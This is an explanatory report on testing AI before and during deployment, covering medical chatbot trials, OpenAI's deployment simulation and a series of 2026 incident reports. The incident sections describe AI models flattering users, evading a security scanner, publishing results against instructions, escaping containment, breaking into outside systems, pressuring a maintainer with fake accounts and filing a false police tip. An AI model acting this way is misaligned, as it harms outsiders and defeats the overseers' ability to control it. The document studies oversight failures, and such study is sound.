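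## Controlled trials and simulations: what can be learned before the public depends on a system

Finding faults before anybody depends on a service is one way to keep the harm from a rollout small, but OpenAI has argued since 2023 that there is a limit to what can be learned in a laboratory. Researchers have since tested AI systems with paid volunteers, in working clinics and on old conversations, and their results give some idea of where that limit lies.

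### Volunteers with imaginary illnesses

In the autumn of 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026). The team wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Volunteers had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

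The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. For comparison, the team gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o simulated the patient.

| Who consulted the model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
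|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the full scenario) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A human volunteer | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Volunteers who used a language model chose the right care about as often as the control group, but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, and when they didn't, it was often because the volunteer had left something out. Volunteers also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

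Standard tests had missed this failure. In several scenarios the models scored over 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while the volunteers using them scored below 20 per cent. Tests with simulated patients were little better at revealing the problem. How often simulated patients named conditions correctly in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

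A sick person who follows advice to lie down in a dark room may never learn that the advice was wrong, so a developer watching real use would probably have missed many of these errors. Bean and colleagues could detect almost all of them because doctors had written down the correct answers beforehand. The researchers paid each volunteer £2.25, or about £3,000 for the whole sample.

A tribunal could test a chatbot for appellants in the same way, with invented decision letters and deadlines that its judges had agreed. It could recruit people who are disabled or speak little English. Van de Poel's conditions create a dilemma over whether to include vulnerable people in a pilot, but volunteers with an invented appeal lose no money if the chatbot makes a mistake.

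The volunteers were not in pain or frightened, so real patients might do better or worse. The models are also two years old, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to the models of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would benefit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks present cases that are already organized, whereas a doctor has to draw the story out of the patient. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first. Such a model might have asked the first headache patient how the pain began.

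### AI Consult in Nairobi

Tests with volunteers cannot show whether a tool helps people who are actually ill. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to find out with AI Consult, a tool it built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge the warning that opens with a red signal, but they still make every decision.

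Penda introduced the tool in stages. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, which gave the company confidence to develop the tool further. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3 per cent of cases. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of visits.

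At that rate, only about one in 3,000 samples of 100 would contain no harmful advice, so chance does not explain the difference. The tool may have changed between the two checks, but more probably the panel recognised harm that Penda's team missed. Sixty-seven of the harmful suggestions reached the final medical record. At this stage, the tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 8.0 per cent of visits, about as often as it gave harmful advice.

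Penda released a redesigned version of the tool in January 2025. Its staff had tested it extensively but missed a fault that appeared in the first month of use in the clinics. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its replies often came too late to be useful. The Common Platform's email system had also failed under volume. An infant with low oxygen levels died during the new version's first month. The tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen, but alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The tool did not leave the infant worse off, but it might have helped if it had worked properly.

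*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. One fewer visit in every 14 had a treatment error.

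Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. Chance could easily explain that difference, and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call.

The doctors were judging written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. The largest gain was a 32 per cent reduction in errors in taking the patient's history, where the two are hard to separate. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct check of a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics, using on-site doctors and laboratory tests.

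OpenAI funded the Penda study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the result, but the interests are still a good reason to want an independent trial.

That trial began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

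Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But the tool again improved the notes, and independent Kenyan doctors were more likely to judge the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

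The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and it probably rules out a benefit that large. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A public body that tries an AI tool in one or two offices cannot measure such effects.

The trial protected its patients better than most of the audited staged releases protected the public. Patients gave written consent after being told that clinicians might use AI. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients had enrolled and could recommend stopping the trial.

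### Minutes saved and decisions improved

In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. A manager who measured only time would have judged the tool a failure, even though clinicians used some of the extra minutes to correct mistakes. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Government trials of office assistants can have the opposite flaw. When the UK government tried Microsoft 365 Copilot across departments in late 2024, it relied on civil servants' own estimates of the time they had saved. Such estimates may help a department decide whether to buy a tool for drafting emails, but they don't measure the quality of official decisions. If an assistant summarises an appeal file in two minutes instead of forty but leaves out the GP's letter, the clerk will still report a saving of 38 minutes. To measure quality, a department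 could give clerks files whose contents it already knows and count what they miss with and without the assistant.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating how a model will behave with real users before any of them have access to it. OpenAI takes a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes a reply to replace the old model's. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour, and another model counts the known kinds, such as lying about having used a tool, to forecast how often they will occur in real use. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to see how close the forecast was.

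In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models. One measure was how often the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common, and they concentrated on behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half. For types of disallowed content, the simulation got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

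A forecast can correctly predict that a behaviour will increase but badly underestimate the size of the increase, so getting the direction right does not establish that a model is safe enough. The median error was 1.5-fold, so if a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

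Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest guess, that nothing would change from the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than this guess. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them for certain before release.

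The method does avoid one serious weakness of ordinary tests, which is that models can often detect them and may behave differently as a result. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but it classified only 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations that way, close to the 5.4 per cent for real conversations.

Deployment Simulation reduces the need to learn from the public but does not remove it, because it replays conversations with people who used an earlier model and were exposed to its mistakes. A tribunal that has never had a chatbot has nothing to replay. It could use conversations from elsewhere, with some loss of accuracy. When Deployment Simulation used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Those were general conversations, and conversations about disability benefit appeals might differ from them much more.

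Past conversations also cannot include uses that nobody has tried yet. If a new model is the first that can read a whole case file, earlier users will not have asked for that. The study left out business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, which are probably how a court office would use such a model. It also graded only the next reply, so it could not detect the kind of loss seen with the Oxford volunteers, who lost much of the useful information after the model had given it. The 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked were types of disallowed content and misconduct such as deception, so a factual error about an appeal deadline might not count.

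Testing before deployment can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still recommends deliberately trying to provoke the worst failures.

Long tasks are harder to replay because the model acts on things outside the conversation. An AI agent might open files, change them and send messages in hundreds of steps. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the files and tools. In a test, a third model tried to tell real recordings from imitations. At first it mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model past responses and a copy of the code, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing. However, the test used their own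 colleagues' programming work, for which they had complete copies of the code.

The digital bank Nubank uses a more limited simulation for its customer service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the simulation can run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes and has caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. It uses stand-ins for any tools that would change a record, so it does not test how the bank's own systems behave. Such a simulation would have missed the Common Platform's lost notifications and the hidden documents in Core Case Data. A court would therefore also need to run dummy cases on a full copy of its system, like the practice environment that judges requested.

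### A tool that nobody acts on

In shadow running, an institution runs a new tool on real cases while people continue to decide them without seeing its output. Suppose a tribunal wants software that reads benefit appeals and lists missing evidence. For three months, the software could read each new appeal while clerks and judges worked as before, so no appellant would depend on it. A judge with no part in those appeals would then examine every case in which the software and the clerk disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest in case both had missed the same letter. The software would need only read access to the files.

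Penda built a shadow mode into AI Consult and used it for the control group. The tool generated alerts for those clinicians' visits but did not display them, which gave Penda the baseline that HMCTS lacked. In the first month, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda concluded that clinicians who could see the alerts were often ignoring them. It fixed the delays and began coaching staff, and the rate among clinicians who could see the alerts fell to 20 per cent, while the control group's stayed at about 40 per cent.

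Shadow running alone would not have revealed that problem, because it tests the tool's advice but not what people do with it. It can also leave somebody without help that the institution already has. One patient in the control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. A tribunal should therefore decide in advance which warnings a person must see at once, such as a warning that a medical report is missing on the morning of a hearing. This would make the comparison slightly less reliable, but the appellant's interest matters more.

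### Drawing lots for who goes first

Once a system has passed these tests, some office has to use it first. Managers usually choose which one, and they may prefer an office with keen staff or simple cases. If that office then does well, nobody can tell whether the software or the choice of office was responsible. Choosing the order at random avoids this problem. Suppose 20 tribunal offices are due to receive new case software. The tribunal draws four by lot to start in January, four more in April, and so on until the last four start the following January. In February it can compare four offices that have the software with 16 that do not.

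Because all the offices work in the same month, a change in the law or a surge in appeals affects both groups. Beginning before the trial starts, each office would check a random sample of files by hand, counting missing documents, missed deadlines and appellants who dropped out. The tribunal would also need to report the results separately for disabled appellants and for those without a representative.

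The draw exposes only people who would have received the system anyway, and it gives later offices a fair chance of avoiding its early faults. It also makes use of a national caseload, which the Kenyan researchers did not have. HMCTS's search for hidden documents covered about 700,000 benefit and child support cases, several times the number of patients the Kenyan study would have needed to detect modest changes in rare events. The comparison would be less powerful than that total suggests, because cases from one office are not independent and the group without the software shrinks at every step.

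Even with a lottery, managers may expand the use of the software before the results are known. If appeals take 37 weeks and a new group of offices starts every three months, most offices will have the software before the first appeals handled with it are decided. The tribunal could use early measures, such as the hand-checked files, to decide on each step, but it would have to wait longer after the first group starts to learn whether the decisions had changed.

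## Incident reports: what deployed AI models revealed, and to whom the harm fell

Trials and simulations miss some faults that real use exposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several since 2025. In most of these cases, the company whose model failed also decided what to investigate and how much to publish. Outsiders who examined some of the same safeguards were less confident in them than the companies were.

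### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. This was more serious than insincere praise because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

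The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures, such as accuracy and safety, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new score and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

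Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly named flattery, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the experts' unease and launched the update, which it later wrote was "the wrong call".

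A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result, because the test measured approval, which flattery increases. The surveys of court users had a similar weakness, since people can be satisfied with a service that has harmed them. HMCTS had also given more weight to a favourable overall evaluation than to a specific warning when it extended Common Platform beyond Derby.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, and the whole episode lasted about five days. It finished the rollout on Friday, watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. HMCTS, by contrast, took between one and two years to fix the fault in Core Case Data after officially identifying it.

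But many people can use a faulty model in five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first notice about the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which means at least 70 million on an average day. If the model's flattery led one in 100,000 of those daily users (an invented rate) to stop taking a medicine or quit a job, about 700 people a day would have made decisions that the rollback could not reverse.

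OpenAI promised to add a test for flattery, to let volunteers try some updates first, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first notice "relatively thin" but compared the longer account to a good engineering report on an outage.

OpenAI also admitted that it had expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update in advance. A public office that tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday could have been using a different model by Friday without knowing it, and its test results would no longer have applied.

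### Small percentages of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a tiny percentage is a large number of people.

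| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

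Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Any population of 800 million includes many people in distress, so the figures do not mean that ChatGPT drove 1.2 million people to consider suicide. Some of them may have found the conversation helpful. To find out whether ChatGPT made them better or worse off, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who did not use it.

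Rare signs are also hard to count. If a detector found all 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would produce about 8 million false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

The last two columns of the table compare an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI estimated how much the update improved on the August 2025 GPT-5 in real use, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o on conversations chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians found smaller improvements and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Their ratings are the more independent evidence, though they worked with OpenAI.

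Neither column shows how many people still received a bad answer, because OpenAI did not say how often the older model answered badly in real use. If it had responded badly to one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, a 65 per cent reduction would still leave 42,000 people a week with a bad answer, or 4,200 if the earlier rate had been one in a hundred.

OpenAI also ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model complied with its guidelines 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer mental health tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the remaining 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

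Real use did help OpenAI find weaknesses. The company admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that it had failed to block some content because its filters rated it as less serious than it was. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). But its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT before the GPT-4o rollback in April, and the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models only in October. Developers can also simulate long conversations, and OpenAI has since built a test from them.

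### Alerts that parents did not receive

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised that it would notify parents of dangerous conversations. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that the company faced "a string of lawsuits" over the harm or deaths of young people. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over records it would not publish itself. Litigation detects harm slowly, as it did with the Post Office's Horizon system, and it begins only after somebody believes the harm has happened.

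The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media charity Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some had worsened since the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived.

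Twelve accounts are enough to show a serious fault, though the sample is small. If alerts worked half the time, there would be about a 1 in 4,000 chance that none of the 12 accounts would produce one. The accounts were new, so the result is weaker evidence about accounts that families have used for months. A parent who receives no alert has no reason to suspect that one was due, just as a victim might not know that a court-ordered tag was missing.

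Around the same time, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). It plans a Community Safety Report in 2027 and tighter limits on the weapons information available to under-18s (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A regular report would make progress easier to follow, particularly if it gave both the number of alerts that should have gone out and the number that did.

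### A model tested on OpenAI's own staff

The strongest case for iterative deployment involves a model the public never used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work on a problem for days without supervision and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use the model and monitored what it did.

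Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this model kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. In one case it published a result on a public website after its user told it to report only inside the company. In another it disguised an access credential so that a security scanner would not detect it. OpenAI's existing tests missed such behaviour because they were designed for shorter tasks and because its controls mostly judged one action at a time.

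OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a series of actions and can pause the model while the user reviews them. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, much as Deployment Simulation replays old conversations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

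This sequence closely matches the theory of iterative deployment. The users were employees who could recognise a fault, report it and stop using the model, and someone was recording what the model did. The company also corrected the fault before giving more people access. The deployment seems to have met most of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment, which is rare in the court and benefits programmes.

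Even so, one of the failures affected people outside OpenAI. The company quickly withdrew the result the model had published, but other researchers had already seen it and used it in a series of record-breaking entries to the same competition, including one from a Claude model. The result was useful and did no apparent harm, but if the model had leaked a case file instead, the leak would have been just as hard to take back.

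Almost everything known about this episode comes from OpenAI. It did not publish how many employees used the model, how many unwanted actions they saw, what share of those the new monitor caught, or how long detection took. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but readers can't judge how reassuring that is without knowing the number of sessions. The account is credible partly because it includes embarrassing details, but it would be more credible if an outsider had reviewed the logs.

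### Two pauses in training

In the same summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

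OpenAI had been monitoring staff use of its models more thoroughly than some of its tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Testing before deployment is supposed to protect the public, but testing a capable model can harm outsiders if the model can reach them.

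In its August statement, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff were to stop the run if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

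An hour may be too long, because the internal model described in July took about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe the model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

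In another failure a month later, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company then decided to train frontier models without live internet access. By November, OpenAI said that a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

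These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delay to fix a known fault. They give less support to the claim that lessons transfer from one model to the next, because a model still found a gap after the company had rebuilt its safeguards twice, first after the internal model's failures and then after the Hugging Face incident. Cutting off internet access is more robust because it does not depend on predicting how the next model will try to get out.

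### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases. In July 2026 it disclosed three, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (Fortune, 2026). The models treated their targets as imaginary because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

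In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Preparing for an outside review had therefore helped to uncover an incident about seven months old.

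Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. However, Claude was checking transcripts of Claude's own behaviour. The search also came long after the events, whereas better monitoring could have stopped a break-in while it was happening.

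Government testers have made a similar mistake. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its own report on the incident and said that no harm resulted, but the maintainer had not agreed to be part of the test.

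### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed other incidents. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or permission, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

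Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and offered to help. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

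The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, and it would be unwise to count on the system to catch a similar message next time. The message read like many genuine tips. If it had reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or taken an interest in an innocent person who fitted the description. It could also have given the victim's family false hope.

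Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirmed that the police had learned of the tip only from Anthropic. A police force cannot easily count false tips that look real, so in this case the chance of detecting the tip depended almost entirely on how well Anthropic searched its own records.

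The police department had not chosen to use Claude and did not know anybody was testing it there. Defendants whose cases went through Common Platform were at least dealing with a system their own courts had adopted, under ministers Parliament could question. Philadelphia's residents had no such connection to Anthropic's test, although their public service bore some of its risk.

Anthropic could have avoided the incident without slowing its research much. Haiku is one of its smaller models, and the task was to practise on ordinary webpages, so saved copies with working forms that weren't connected to the live sites would probably have been good enough. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations by the time it disclosed the incidents. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended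 actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reported that the White House also directed AI companies to secure their systems.

### METR's review and the fears of staff

In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It relied on a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR examined part of that argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

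As of July, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, and that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

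This reassurance may not last as iterative deployment continues. If today's models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, a good record with them is weak evidence that a model with those abilities will be safe. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR material that weakened Anthropic's own case. Most of the other accounts had no comparable outside reviewer.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these internal models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.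 Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the incidents of 2026 support that view.

Staff fears are weaker evidence than documented incidents, but these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and early warnings from people who work closely with a system have often proved useful. HMCTS's technical staff warned of lost data years before managers acted, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before its users did.

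### Quick repairs and slow discovery

The incidents differ most in how long the developer took to notice.

| Incident | Time until the developer detected it | Time from detection to correction or notice | Who bore the harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 2 days to roll back | ChatGPT users |
| Poor responses to users in distress | Unknown | Still incomplete in October 2026 | People in crisis and their families |
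| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Not published | Not published | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Up to about 7 months | Within weeks | Outside organisations |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days to tell the police | Philadelphia's police and public |

When the developer could identify a specific fault, it usually responded within days or weeks. An AI company can change a model for every user at once, whereas HMCTS had to coordinate ten main suppliers and hundreds of courts. In the earlier model of detection and delay, most of the harm built up while the office was fixing a known fault, but in these AI incidents more of it could build up before anyone at the company knew about the fault.

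Problems were found fastest when many people could see them and complain to the developer, and slowest when the affected organisation had no relationship with the developer and could not tell that an AI model was responsible. Affected companies may have lawyers and security teams, and the Hugging Face break-in led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ABC News. A claimant whose appeal fails because an official relied on a bad AI summary is in a much weaker position. The developer might be able to correct the model in two days, but only after somebody traces the failed appeal to it.

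## Official reviews and rules: AI pilots in courts, hospitals and public offices

British officials use AI to write records that can affect a person's liberty. By June 2026, every probation officer in England and Wales had Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. If its notes include a missed appointment but leave out the hospital visit that caused it, the next officer to read the file may draw the wrong conclusion. Public bodies in the United States have given similar tools to doctors and business owners, and official reviewers have begun to examine the results.

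### Scan, pilot, scale

The Ministry of Justice's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" policy is to look for promising ideas, test them on a small scale and expand the ones that work. The online roadmap in its *AI Action Plan for Justice*, published in July 2025, schedules the first pilots for 2025, the expansion of successful ones for 2026 and "system-wide AI integration" for 2027. In the plan, the ministry also promises rigorous testing, especially where decisions affect liberty, safety or individual rights.

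These commitments may conflict, because the ministry chose a year for system-wide use before it had the pilot results. HMCTS got into difficulty with Common Platform in a similar way. The dates may slip anyway, since delivery is "subject to funding" and the ministry admits to "significant infrastructure gaps" in its plan, according to Civil Service World's *'AI for all': MoJ launches AI action plan for civil servants*.

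Most AI tools for courts were still at an early stage in 2026. In February, Computer Weekly reported that HMCTS would try out J-AI, an assistant that helps judges schedule hearings and flags cases that need attention. In June, the Ministry of Justice announced AI legal assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, which did not yet exist. It promised to test them first in "highly controlled environments", which is the right order because a mistake there is less likely to harm a defendant. The ministry was also trying out a transcription tool for judges in the immigration and asylum tribunals before deciding whether to extend it. In the New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), the Law Society's chief executive said that the Crown Court pilot "must be thoroughly evaluated".

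So far the ministry has mostly publicised time savings. It estimates that Justice Transcribe could free 18,750 "calendar days" a year. That equals the 450,000 staff hours in a National Audit Office (NAO) case study reported by Scottish Legal News' *England*, or about 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours. But the NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time. These estimates also don't measure how often the notes are wrong. If the probation service keeps the recordings, it could check this by comparing them with a random sample of notes.

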